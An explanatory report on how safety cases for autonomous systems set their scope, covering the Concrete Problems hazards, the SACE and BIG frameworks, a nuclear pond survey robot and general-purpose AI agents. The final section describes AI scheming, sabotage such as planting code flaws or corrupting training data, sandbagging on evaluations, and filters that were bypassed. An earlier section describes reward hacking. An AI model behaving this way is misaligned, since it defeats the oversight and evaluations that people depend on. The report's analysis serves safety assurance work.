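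## Which safety problems fall inside and outside the scope

Updating a safety case helps only with the hazards it covers. Some hazards remain even if all four assumptions hold, and the writer must either cover them with arguments in the case or leave them to someone else.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe five ways in which a machine learning system can cause accidents. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office:

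- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can then clean faster, and its reward takes no account of vases.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward by seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Costly oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put lost phones aside, but nobody has time to judge every item it handles in training.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
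- Distributional shift: the robot has never seen a pet before, and washes one with soap.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Insufficient oversight arises when people know the right objective but checking the system against it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and failures under distributional shift can occur even with the right objective, because the system has learned too little about its surroundings.

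A safety case may also have to deal with manipulated inputs, interaction between systems, over-trust, hazards that nobody has identified, and harm through information, such as a wrong diagnosis. The table shows whether each of the four assumptions removes or reduces each of the ten problems. Here "isolated" means the system has no network connection and doesn't encounter other autonomous systems. "Removes" means the problem can't occur in use while the assumption holds, and "reduces" means it becomes rarer or less harmful.

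| Problem | Isolated | No learning in use | People absent | Simple environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Reward hacking | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Costly oversight | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces |
| Unsafe exploration | Reduces | Removes | Reduces | Reduces |
| Distributional shift | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces |
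| Manipulated inputs | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| Interaction between systems | Removes | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| Over-trust | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves |
| Unknown hazards | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Harm through information | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |

These entries are judgements and may differ for a particular system, but only two of the forty are "removes". Most entries in the column for people are "reduces" because an empty room limits the harm without changing the behaviour, so a robot that has learned to hide mess will still hide it when nobody is there.

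### What a fixed model can still do wrong

A system explores when it tries an action to learn from the result. A fixed model can't learn in use, so any exploration happens beforehand, during training. Developers can let it explore in a simulator, or within limits where any mistake is recoverable, such as a drone flying high enough for a pilot to rescue it. Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators can't capture every complex situation. That exploration moves the hazard to the developer's test site, which needs a separate safety case covering the people who work there.

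A fixed model can do the same damage without exploring. For example, a robot trained in a simulator without electrical sockets may put its mop in every socket it encounters.

Reward hacks persist for a different reason. The model learns them from the reward during training and keeps them after the reward stops. Suppose the cleaning robot has learned to push rubbish under the rug. Its developers freeze the weights and test it by measuring how much mess its camera can see. The robot gets full marks because the test repeats the mistake in the reward. Freezing the weights gives the developers time to find the hack, but they need a measure that wasn't used in training, such as having a person look under the rug.

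*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of harmful behaviour that developers caught before use. A reinforcement learning model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. Across 2,160 patient cases, clinicians had made a large change in 3%, while the model would have done so in 35%. Its objective did not account for sudden changes, much as the cleaning robot's objective did not account for vases.

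The developers added a penalty for changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, gave the model information about the relative change in dose, and retrained it. The figure fell to 8%, a large improvement but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The penalty and the test used the same limit, so we can't tell from these results whether the new model recommends many changes just below it, such as 0.74.

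### What the other assumptions leave behind

Preventing side effects is a hard research problem when an AI system's surroundings are unrestricted. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising a robot for every change to its environment, but a simple penalty would also make the robot resist changes that other people make. They also consider keeping the robot out of situations where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Doing this in general requires a measure of the robot's influence, and one existing measure assigns only one bit to a button that cuts power to a million houses. A bounded safety case doesn't need a general measure to keep the robot out of the electronics room, because the operator can lock the door.

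When oversight takes a lot of human time, the main benefit of a fixed model is that the judging needed for training ends at release, whereas a robot that keeps learning needs judges for as long as it runs. Even so, if a person needs two minutes to judge whether the robot dealt correctly with an item, judging 100,000 training items would take more than 3,300 hours. Developers would probably judge a sample and, for the rest, train the robot on a signal that takes less human time, which could bring back reward hacking.

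An attacker can't teach a fixed model new behaviour while it is in use. But anyone who obtains a copy can practise on it until they find an input that fools it, and the same input will then fool every other copy. A simple environment doesn't help much against attackers, since they will look for inputs that the developers' description leaves out. Nor does a simple environment prevent harmful interaction between systems. In a flash crash, for example, each trading program may respond to little more than a price.

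Over-trust can get worse as the assumptions make a system more reliable. If the diagnostic network is wrong about one image in 10,000 and a doctor checks 50 images a day, the doctor will encounter an error about once every 200 working days, and few people would stay alert for that long.

Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that systems which only make recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control machinery. This seems too optimistic for a diagnostic network, whose recommendation can kill a patient. The four assumptions do little about such harm, so the writer has to treat it as a hazard in its own right. Habli and colleagues show how to do this for a satellite that detects wildfires. Emergency services could miss a fire, or could waste time on a false alarm while a real fire burns elsewhere. The requirements for the service therefore include:

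- locating each fire to within 200 metres
- warning the emergency services within three hours of its start
- recognising 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument records
- raising no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month

A service that meets these requirements may still miss one recorded fire in twenty. The fire brigade needs to know this so that it doesn't close its lookout towers.

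### Three levels of difficulty

Alexander and colleagues sort safety problems by how close engineers are to solving them.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Close to solved | Comparing inputs in use with those from development; having a person check a sample of the outputs; keeping an advisory system advisory |
| No clear solution | Verifying a model that learned offline; making sure a driver is ready to take over; measuring how thoroughly testers have tested a system |
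| Perhaps unsolvable | Harmful learning in a system that learns in use; unknown hazards; interaction between independently designed systems; confidence in new types of hardware |

All five of Amodei's problems are classed at the hardest level for systems that learn in use. If the model no longer changes once it is in use, harmful learning moves down a level, because the developers have to verify only one model, which they can examine. If the imaging network is restricted to approved scanners, the developers have to compare images instead of dealing with an open environment, and that task is at the easiest level. Keeping other autonomous systems away removes the problem of interacting with them.

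Strict assumptions don't make every problem easy. The imaging network has a fixed model and a short list of scanners, yet verifying it is still at the middle level of difficulty. A separate team should test it on separate data, but nobody has settled how much independence is enough. The test data should include difficult cases, such as corrupted images, whose correct diagnosis may be hard to establish. Engineers also lack an agreed list of the typical errors of neural networks. Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone can safely deploy much of interest by solving only the easiest problems.

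Some problems stay at the hardest level whatever the writer assumes. A new kind of processor can fail in new ways even if it runs a fixed model in an empty room. Each assumption reduces the number of unknown hazards, but no assumption can rule them all out.

Alexander and colleagues also reject some apparent shortcuts. One is to license an autonomous system the way people license drivers or guide dogs, with a training course and an examination. Examinations work for people because examiners know roughly how a person who passes will handle a new situation, but they don't know this about a neural network. Another is to have the system explain each decision. Explanations help in an accident investigation, but nobody could read enough of them to become confident in the system's behaviour as a whole.

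### What has changed since 2018

The middle level has changed the most. Developers can now use published methods, such as AMLAS and its reinforcement learning version, for models that learn offline. Alexander's working group has also turned many of the problems into objectives. Under SCSC (2022), developers should protect against distributional shift, tolerate inputs unlike those in training, resist deliberate attacks, and prevent unauthorised adaptation. They should also consider over-reliance, which it treats as a form of misuse.

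An appendix outlines how much work some of these objectives might take. At the basic level, developers have to be able to detect a shift across many inputs. At the highest level, they also have to detect a single unusual input and test whether their detection methods work. The basic level can be enough for a component that a highly reliable subsystem monitors, so reliable monitoring can reduce the evidence developers need about the AI. SCSC cautioned in 2022 that the objectives rested more on theory than on practice, and did not yet consider them "proven through use".

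Developers can also use AI to look for unknown hazards. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) argues that in an open world, safety depends less on guaranteeing known operating conditions and more on anticipating unexpected ones. It uses AI agents to generate unusual scenarios, which could reveal hazards that engineers would miss. But the agents may miss the same hazards, since they learned from what people have written.

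Progress on the hardest level is less obvious. Aviation regulators still have no accepted way to approve a system that learns while in use, and the San Francisco power cut showed that even cars from one company can obstruct each other. Safety cases still usually exclude these problems by assumption.

### What SACE leaves to others

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues list what their guidance leaves out and, for most items, where developers should look instead.

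| Left out of SACE | Who or what should cover it |
|---|---|
| Safety work after deployment | Operational safety management, normally the operator's job |
| Several autonomous systems that collaborate | No particular owner; the guidance cites examples of work on collaborative robots |
| Law and ethics | Separate guidance |
| The meaning of "sufficiently safe" | Acceptance criteria that someone supplies at the start |
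| Machine learning components | AMLAS |
| Ordinary safety engineering | The developer's existing safety process |

The SACE guidance excludes work after deployment, even though the top claim of its template is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. A developer could therefore complete every stage of the guidance and still have no evidence that anyone maintains the system properly. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a body that writes guidelines for the car industry, covers the whole life of the vehicle, including manufacture, maintenance and decommissioning, but deals only with harm to people.

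The acceptance criteria can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a driverless taxi service causes one death per 100 million miles, slightly fewer than the American average of 1.09. The service passes if the criterion is "no worse than human drivers" and fails if it is "ten times safer". Hawkins and colleagues explain that the choice is difficult because people may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a human operator, and because someone has to weigh the new risks that autonomy creates against the accidents it prevents. SACE assumes that somebody has already chosen the criteria.

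The objectives from Alexander's working group also have exclusions. The 2022 version leaves out ethics and effects on society other than safety. SCSC's 2024 version still includes very little on legal requirements and leaves the competence of the staff who design and develop a system to the organisation. The objectives do cover training for the people who oversee the system.

### When an exclusion is legitimate

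For each hazard a safety case excludes, its writer should be able to say that someone can enforce the assumption behind the exclusion, that someone else is responsible for the hazard, and that the system is still worth having under the restriction.

In *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, Müller, Jung and colleagues accept that an assumption can take the place of some safety work, such as monitoring, but they want the developer to state it and be sure that it holds for the intended use. They reviewed 40 approaches published between 2016 and early 2020. Of these, 23% assumed a static environment, and another 47% used a fixed model of a changing one. They found one approach to checking safety on roundabouts that assumes all vehicles follow the traffic rules. A car maker can't ensure that, whereas a hospital can control which scanners feed its diagnostic network. Such assumptions may be fine in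 research that aims to solve one part of a problem, but a company that copies the method also takes on its assumptions.

Someone owns a hazard only if they know about it, have accepted it and can control it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a safety case state what it assures, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope. In its example, the company RobotCorp uses an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures the agent as configured, but relies on the underlying model without assuring it.

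*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro applies to internal deployment and to severe harm. Neither that case nor RobotCorp's would cover an ordinary robot accident at a customer's site. RobotCorp would need a specific commitment from its supplier, or would have to treat the model as untrusted and limit what it can do.

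Excluding a safety problem from the scope can remove the system's benefit without anyone noticing, and an exclusion that does this is also hard to enforce. Suppose a hospital buys the diagnostic network because its doctors spend 100 hours a week reading 1,000 images, at six minutes each. The safety case then requires a doctor to read every image independently before seeing the network's answer. This is a sensible precaution, but the doctors still spend 100 hours a week reading images. The network might catch some of their mistakes, which could make it worth buying, but the hospital should then justify the purchase on those grounds. If it still expects to save time, the staff will be under pressure to skip the independent reading, and the assumption that they do it will probably fail.

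The writer of a safety case should also record the reasons for excluding problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies on whether their exclusions are "clearly justified and documented". One framework scored 25%. The assessment commends the company for naming the outside parties who influenced its choices, but finds that it did not adequately explain why it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, among other risks.

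### Whether a narrow scope hides risk

A common objection to bounded safety cases is that they let developers address only the risks they can argue about and leave out the rest. The top claim of the Google DeepMind case, for example, is about avoiding severe harm, but the outside reviewers concluded that the case seems to cover only harm from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

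The company's wider safety framework adds misuse and AI research. The reviewers point out that these categories still leave out simple mistakes, the effects of several AIs together, and combinations such as a person misusing a misaligned model. The case also doesn't define severe harm. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that much of the world depends on.

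Mistakes are an important omission. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone came to $2 billion or more, which exceeds the threshold of $1 billion that the reviewers chose for severe harm. Nobody had to deceive anyone to cause it. (Another of their examples, a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012, cost a little over $460 million, so it falls short of their own threshold.)

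In a related criticism, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that the literature on safety cases for the most advanced AI models concentrates on a few catastrophic hazards, whereas safety engineers begin by scoping the system and its context and identifying the hazards. Some definitions in that literature leave out other harms to focus the analysis.

Habli and colleagues take the objection furthest. Their BIG argument (the letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded) is a template for a safety case about the whole system and its place in society. It has an argument at each of three layers:

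- Ethics: the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed among everyone affected.
- System: the machine or procedure around the AI is safe, both inside and outside its operating context. This layer uses SACE.
- Model: the AI meets the safety requirements that come from the system. This layer uses AMLAS for a model with a specific purpose, and tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards for a general-purpose one.

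BIG shares three of its seven authors with SACE, and its template fills some of SACE's gaps. Its ethics layer covers the trade-offs behind the acceptance criteria that SACE takes as given. This layer must also show that no group bears risk without benefit. A test of driverless cars might fail this requirement if it used the streets of a district that the service would never cover.

One example is a robot that helps people with limited movement dress at home. A narrow safety case might cover how hard the robot pulls on a sleeve. But the robot also has to monitor someone who is partly undressed, so the ethics argument must address privacy and dignity. More monitoring might detect a fall sooner but would also be more intrusive, and a case that covered only injuries would leave out that drawback.

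The reply to the BIG argument is that nobody can check a safety case that covers everything. Six people reviewed the Google DeepMind case, which has two main branches, and each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Reviewing twenty arguments of that size would take about 80 person-months. The reviewers would also have to check 190 pairs of arguments for contradictions.

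*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that building and maintaining assurance cases by hand is slow and prone to inconsistencies, especially when the system changes quickly, and proposes more automation. Software could produce a large safety case faster, but someone would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires complex reasoning and a large amount of evidence, and they say case studies on real AI systems are urgently needed. They also accept that narrowly focused studies can provide stronger and more detailed evidence. There are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, which makes the top layer the hardest to check.

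The objection holds where a claim is broader than the argument supporting it, and developers can easily fix that by narrowing the claim. It is less convincing as a reason to put everything into one argument. The BIG template is probably most useful as an overview, because its modules let different people check different parts while someone keeps track of how the parts fit together.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording, for each doubt about a safety case, which component it concerns and under what conditions it arises. A component with no cards may be sound, or nobody may have examined it. Developers could keep a similar list of hazards, including the excluded ones, and name an owner for each. For the diagnostic network, the list might make the equipment manager responsible for unapproved scanners and the IT department responsible for attacks on the image software. If nobody is listed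 for over-trust, the hospital needs to assign an owner before it switches the network on.

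## Worked example of a survey robot in a nuclear storage pond

A published safety case for a robot that maps a pond of spent nuclear fuel contains several exclusions of this kind. The case is in Anderson's *Safety Case Framework for Autonomous Robotics for Nuclear* (2022), and *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) explains the reasoning. ONR and Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in north-west England, commented on the case. The robot is hypothetical, so parts of the case are placeholders for unwritten documents.

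The pond is more than 10 metres deep, and workers will eventually have to clear it. Sediment limits what a camera hanging from a crane can see. The robot would move around the pond by itself and combine camera images with lidar and sonar.

### What the case leaves out

*Other O1.1 Assumptions* limits the case in several ways:

- It covers only the risks from the robot's physical presence and movement. It leaves out the risks from the data the robot collects and from how people analyse that data.
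- It takes the hazards of the environment as known. Radiation that makes the robot malfunction, for instance, is just another hazard.
- Commissioning, operation, recovery, maintenance and disposal should each have a separate safety case.
- It deals only with the issues that AI adds, so it isn't a complete safety case for the robot.

The entry "operation" is puzzling because the top claim is that the robot is adequately safe to operate. Anderson probably means that each phase needs its own case and that this one covers operation, which includes testing in the pond.

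Excluding data from the safety case is hard to defend. Anderson justifies the robot by the map it makes, since workers who know where the most significant items are can spend less time at risk beside the pond. If the map is wrong, they may spend more time there, or lift something they didn't expect. The safety case includes the benefit of the data but not the harm it could do. Another safety case could cover that harm, but somebody would have to write it before anyone relied on the map.

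Leaving out recovery may also hide some risk. If the robot stops against the side of the pond and can't move off, a person may have to fetch it, and one reason for using an autonomous robot was to keep people away from the pond.

### Two ways to prevent a collision

Anderson and Dennis offer two methods. Method 1 is a guard made of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. The guard contains no software, which makes its reliability much easier to test and quantify. But it can only stop the robot, whereas a more sophisticated system could steer around the obstacle or reverse.

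In Anderson's argument, even this simple guard depends on the assumption that propeller speed is limited, because the guard couldn't react in time if the propellers turned too fast. A sensor counts the turns of a magnet on the propeller shaft, and the power goes off if the count is too high.

Method 2 lets the robot avoid obstacles by itself. It uses an image classifier to detect them, but Anderson and Dennis think it isn't yet feasible to base a safety claim on a machine learning component like this. They therefore add an independent sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar. If either the classifier or the sensor reports an obstacle, a controller that follows written rules determines how to avoid it. Engineers verify the rules by model checking, in which a program checks every state the rules can reach for violations of the requirements.

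Model checking works only for a fairly small set of rules. According to Anderson's assumptions for Method 2, verification could take more than 24 hours if there are over 100,000 states, which is likely once there are more than 16 events and actions. The stated formula squares the number of events and actions, but 16 squared is only 256. Two to the power of 17 is 131,072, which fits much better. If the formula should be a power of two, each extra event or action doubles the number of states. The controller can therefore make only a few high-level decisions, and the classifier has to make the complex ones.

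In the argument about independence, Anderson acknowledges that the controller and the independent sensor share a power supply. This may do little harm, because the robot is in its safe state when its propellers have no power. A wrong rule would be more serious, because the robot has no second way of making decisions. Separate monitors check the controller's decisions while it runs, but like the controller, they take their input from the sensors.

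Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that Method 1 is usable now. Method 2 needs better tools, since the verification software is an academic project written for Java and can't check timing. A timer would have to stop the robot if the controller took too long to respond.

### The published figures

The calculation is in *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate*. ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", the British requirement to take every reasonable measure that reduces a risk. Anderson counts two hazards. In a collision, the robot could damage the side of the pond and let contaminated water escape. Its propellers could also splash water up to a metre beyond the edge. Each hazard accounts for fewer than two dangerous failures a year, so the total is at most four a year before any protection. Multiplying this by the chance that the protection fails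 gives:

- Method 1: 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004 accidents a year, or one in 2,500 years
- Method 2: 4 × 0.0003 = 0.0012 accidents a year, or one in about 830 years

The consequences are small. Anderson puts the radiation dose to a worker on site at less than 2 millisieverts (mSv) and the dose to the public at zero. A splash would contain less than 20 millilitres, and a containment wall would hold any water that leaked. The calculation leaves out ageing and other activities that could trigger the protection more often, and Anderson says a real safety case should include them.

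Anderson gives the four failures in "pdfy", which seems to stand for probability of dangerous failure per year. A probability can't be 4, so the figure must be an expected number of failures per year. Method 1's 0.0001 is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), which has no unit of time, so multiplying the two gives a number of accidents per year, as it should.

Anderson also labels Method 2's 0.0003 "pdfy", but multiplying two yearly rates doesn't give a yearly rate. The calculation works only if 0.0003 is a pfd as well. It is also unclear how Anderson arrives at 0.0003, because the argument includes only 0.0001 per demand for the sensor and 0.0001 per year for the verified controller with its monitors. The remaining 0.0001 may be a safety margin, since Anderson describes the total as conservative.

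A yearly rate and a pfd can differ a lot even if both are written as 0.0001. If a part breaks 0.0001 times a year on average and engineers inspect it annually, the chance that it is broken when the robot needs it is about 0.00005. With an inspection every ten years, the chance is about 0.0005. (This conversion suits parts that wear out. A mistake in the rules could be there from the first day.)

Anderson warns that a pfd of 0.0001 is "difficult to attain" for the whiskers, even with components of the highest safety grade and four channels that can each stop the robot. One likely reason is that a single cause, such as corrosion, can disable all four channels. If each channel fails on 1% of demands, and 5% of those failures have such a shared cause, then all four fail together on at least 0.05% of demands, five times the published figure.

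The calculation also applies the same 0.0001 to collisions and splashes. Whiskers react to contact, but a propeller can splash water over the edge without the robot touching anything. The limit on propeller speed may help, but a reviewer should ask for separate evidence about splashes. If the guard did nothing to prevent splashes, there could be nearly two a year.

A low accident rate doesn't settle whether the risk is ALARP. Anderson thinks ONR might see the whiskers as a practicable addition to Method 2, even for a dose below 2 mSv. A developer who chose Method 2 alone would then have to explain why the robot has no whiskers.

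### Changing one assumption at a time

The variations below are illustrative and do not come from Anderson and Dennis. The table gives accidents per year for those that change a number.

| What changes | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| The whisker guard fails on 0.01 of demands | 0.04 | 0.0012 |
| The classifier fails twice as often | 0.0008 | 0.0024 |
| The classifier fails on each of 1,000 approaches to the side | 0.1 | 0.3 |

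If the whiskers' probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.01, an accident happens every 25 years on average. Anderson suggests adding a short-range sonar that cuts the power when it detects an obstacle ahead. If the sonar also had a pfd of 0.01 and failed independently of the whiskers, the combined pfd would return to 0.0001. But both devices cut power to the propellers, so a relay that stuck closed could defeat both.

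Suppose engineers retrain the classifier for a new camera, and it makes twice as many dangerous mistakes. The robot now has up to eight dangerous failures a year, so both results double. Anderson writes that the classifier's failure rate drives the original figure of four a year, so that figure is a claim about the classifier, even though Method 2 officially makes no safety claim about it. The safety case therefore depends on the classifier getting no worse, although the case's list of assumptions doesn't mention learning.

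Regulators may not accept any figure for the classifier. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund* (2023) describes workshops on AI in the nuclear industry, where participants concluded that nobody could yet make a numerical claim about an AI component. The report recommends assuming that the component fails every time if the consequences could be significant. This isn't a formal regulatory position, and the doses at the pond may be too small for it to apply. But if the robot approached the side 1,000 times a year and the classifier failed each time, Method 1 would allow an accident every ten years.

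Anderson and Dennis say the developers need at least a minimal claim about how often the guard has to act, because frequent stops would damage its parts and might lead operators to ignore it or switch it off.

Suppose a maintenance job puts six people within a metre of the pond's edge. A splash is no more likely than before, but it could now expose all six. The writer would have to redo the dose argument, considering where the water might land and what the workers are wearing. If one of the six is a visitor, the writer would also have to recheck the public's dose of zero.

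The estimate of 2 mSv also assumes that the water comes from the top 5 centimetres of the pond. The dose could be higher if the propellers stirred up more radioactive water from below. For doses between 2 and 20 mSv, Anderson would consider using both methods together, or adding a timer to Method 2 that cuts the power if the controller hasn't avoided the obstacle in time.

The survey is meant to help people clear the pond, so the pond's contents will eventually move. To keep verification short, engineers might set the model checker to assume that some events never happen together, such as an obstacle in front of the robot and another behind it. If a crane shifts a container, the robot could meet both at once. The proof would still be correct but wouldn't cover this situation. Method 1 doesn't rely on a model of the pond, although the whiskers might have to act more often.

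If the operator adds a radio link so that staff can watch the survey from another building, someone has to reopen the security analysis. The safety case treats cyber security as a separate group of hazards and cites *Evidence E1.2.2.1.2.1 Hazard identification, security and analysis report* to support the claim that someone has identified and dealt with them. An attacker who could steer the robot might drive it at the wall 100 times in an afternoon. Even if the whiskers work as well as the case claims, the chance of at least one collision would be about 1%, or 25 times the published figure for a whole year. With Method 2, the attacker might also be able to replace the verified rules.

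### A robotic glovebox

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) uses a real glovebox, a sealed container for handling hazardous material, with two robot arms. The AI, which was hypothetical, would use cameras to find a radioactive sample and guide it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. The team came from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, an engineering firm and the University of York. It included Richard Hawkins, who helped write SACE, so this wasn't an independent test of the SACE guidance.

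The team listed the decisions the AI would face and looked for harm that could result if the AI's model of the glovebox was wrong. For example, an arm carrying an object might continue along its path even though its own mounting frame was in the way. The impact could breach the glovebox, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame.

The sealed container made this work easier. Operators control its pressure, humidity and lighting, so few changes in these conditions could endanger a person. There were still too many possible tasks to analyse, so the team limited itself to four: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying objects. It excluded passing items out of the glovebox, which it knew to be hazardous, because the technology wasn't ready. This exclusion is reasonable as long as nobody lets the robot perform that task.

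When Mulvana and colleagues wrote their paper, the project was about 40% complete and had finished two of SACE's eight stages. They expect a first project of this kind to spend roughly twice as much time on safety assurance. SACE required them to validate the output of each stage, but the 2022 version they used didn't explain how. They relied on peer review to judge whether they had considered all the relevant conditions, which they acknowledge leaves some uncertainty.

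They also conclude that developers can't apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because the analysis is supposed to shape the design. But their own project had hardware from the start, and they expect very few autonomous systems in the nuclear industry to be designed from scratch, so future teams will probably face the same conflict. Their finding that a fixed sequence of movements could easily replace an autonomous decision in many cases may save more work.

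Participants in the ONR and Environment Agency workshops also discussed a robotic glovebox. To justify letting it run autonomously, they suggested a container strong enough to withstand any force from a faulty arm. Like the whiskers in the pond, such a container would still work if the AI made a mistake.

Three years later, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reported only limited examples of AI operating at nuclear installations, particularly in safety-related roles. The project looked at fixed models that each do a single task, and found no fundamental conflict with British regulation. One model would pick out certain items of radioactive waste for sorting, and a gamma detector that doesn't use AI would then check them. The model's detection performance is about 80%. Staff who currently sort the waste by hand send nothing to the wrong category, and the developers aim to match that.

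## General-purpose AI agents

The waste-sorting model does one job in one kind of building. One copy of an AI agent built on a general-purpose model may repair a customer's software while another answers someone else's email, and both can use the web, other programs and saved notes. None of the four assumptions holds in its usual form for such an agent, so developers replace each with a weaker one.

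| Usual assumption | Replacement for agents | What the safety case still takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The system is isolated | Limits on permissions | Permissions that are harmless alone are harmless together |
| It does not learn in use | A named, fixed model version | Saved notes and new tools change little |
| People are absent or at a known distance | Terms of use, vetting and filters | Users comply, or the filters stop those who don't |
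| The environment is simple enough to describe | Tests on a sample of tasks | The sample resembles real use |

### What the replacements are worth

A limit on permissions leaves the agent connected but blocks particular actions, such as making payments. Engineers can enforce it outside the model, so it is much better than an instruction in a prompt. But permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. An agent that can both read confidential files and send email can leak those files, though neither permission is enough alone. Someone therefore has to consider every pair of tools, and twelve tools form 66 pairs.

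These limits may achieve little for an agent that does a lot of a company's work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily for its own coding and research. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it could still attempt most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. The company concluded that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of these actions. In a May 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic was also sceptical that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

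A safety case can name a fixed version of the agent instead of making an assumption about learning, provided the operator also controls the agent's saved notes. But a named version soon goes out of date. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 on 20 August and finalised the report on 26 October. The report sets conditions for extending its conclusions to later models, which Claude Opus 4.1 met but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

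Terms of use restrict how customers may use a model, like a rule against starting a robot arm until the room is empty. The arm's operator can check the room, but a model's developer often can't see what its customers are doing. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged that the company knew less about outside use of its models than about its own use, although it expected outside users to include major governments and rival AI developers.

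Restricting access to a model does more to bound a safety case than publishing terms of use. The February report lists eight pathways by which a model could sabotage an organisation's work, two of which involve other AI developers and governments. The April assessment of Mythos Preview omits both because only a small set of outside customers had access to the model. They were back on the list by August, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's outline of that month's risk report.

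Filters that block dangerous requests protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. Anthropic's February risk rating for biological and chemical weapons relied partly on such filters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that in August the company retroactively raised that rating from "very low" to "low". A safety case that relies on filters therefore needs a claim about which traffic bypasses them.

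Nobody can write an operational domain model for every task that people might give an agent, so developers test a sample. If an agent completes 3,000 sampled tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1,000 serious failures per million tasks. This bound holds only if the sample represents real use, but malicious users deliberately choose harmful tasks and may choose ones that no tester thought of.

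### The inability argument

Because these replacements are so weak, developers have instead argued that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. For example, if a robot arm is too weak to hurt anyone, its safety case does not need an assumption about who is in the room.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues observed in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers then relied primarily on inability arguments. The paper expresses the aim as a conditional probability, the chance that an AI causes an unacceptable outcome if it schemes (covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend). If that chance is small enough, nobody has to estimate how likely scheming is. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro takes this approach.

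*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the standard steps for arguing that an AI system is unable to cause harm. A red team identifies harmful strategies that users or AI systems could follow, then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those strategies. Developers train the model further on these tasks (fine-tuning), and it still fails. The conclusion also requires that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems are.

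In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to cyberattacks. In one of their scenarios, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They recommend testing the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. The model passes the safety test if it can't raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

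This argument makes three assumptions that can fail separately.

**The tests drew out the model's full ability.** Evaluators may not try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little improvement. Even then, a hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also choose tasks the model does badly.

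Attackers can usually make more attempts than testers. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 test attempts in a row, but an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of this. By 2026, sandbagging on safety research was first on Anthropic's list of pathways.

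**Later tools add little.** This assumption can fail because agents depend heavily on the software around the model, and small improvements compound over a long task. If a model has a 0.7 probability of completing each step of a ten-step attack, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A new tool that raises the probability for each step to 0.9 increases the overall success rate to about 35%. Developers can watch public leaderboards for new techniques and set their thresholds cautiously, but some users will keep their improvements secret.

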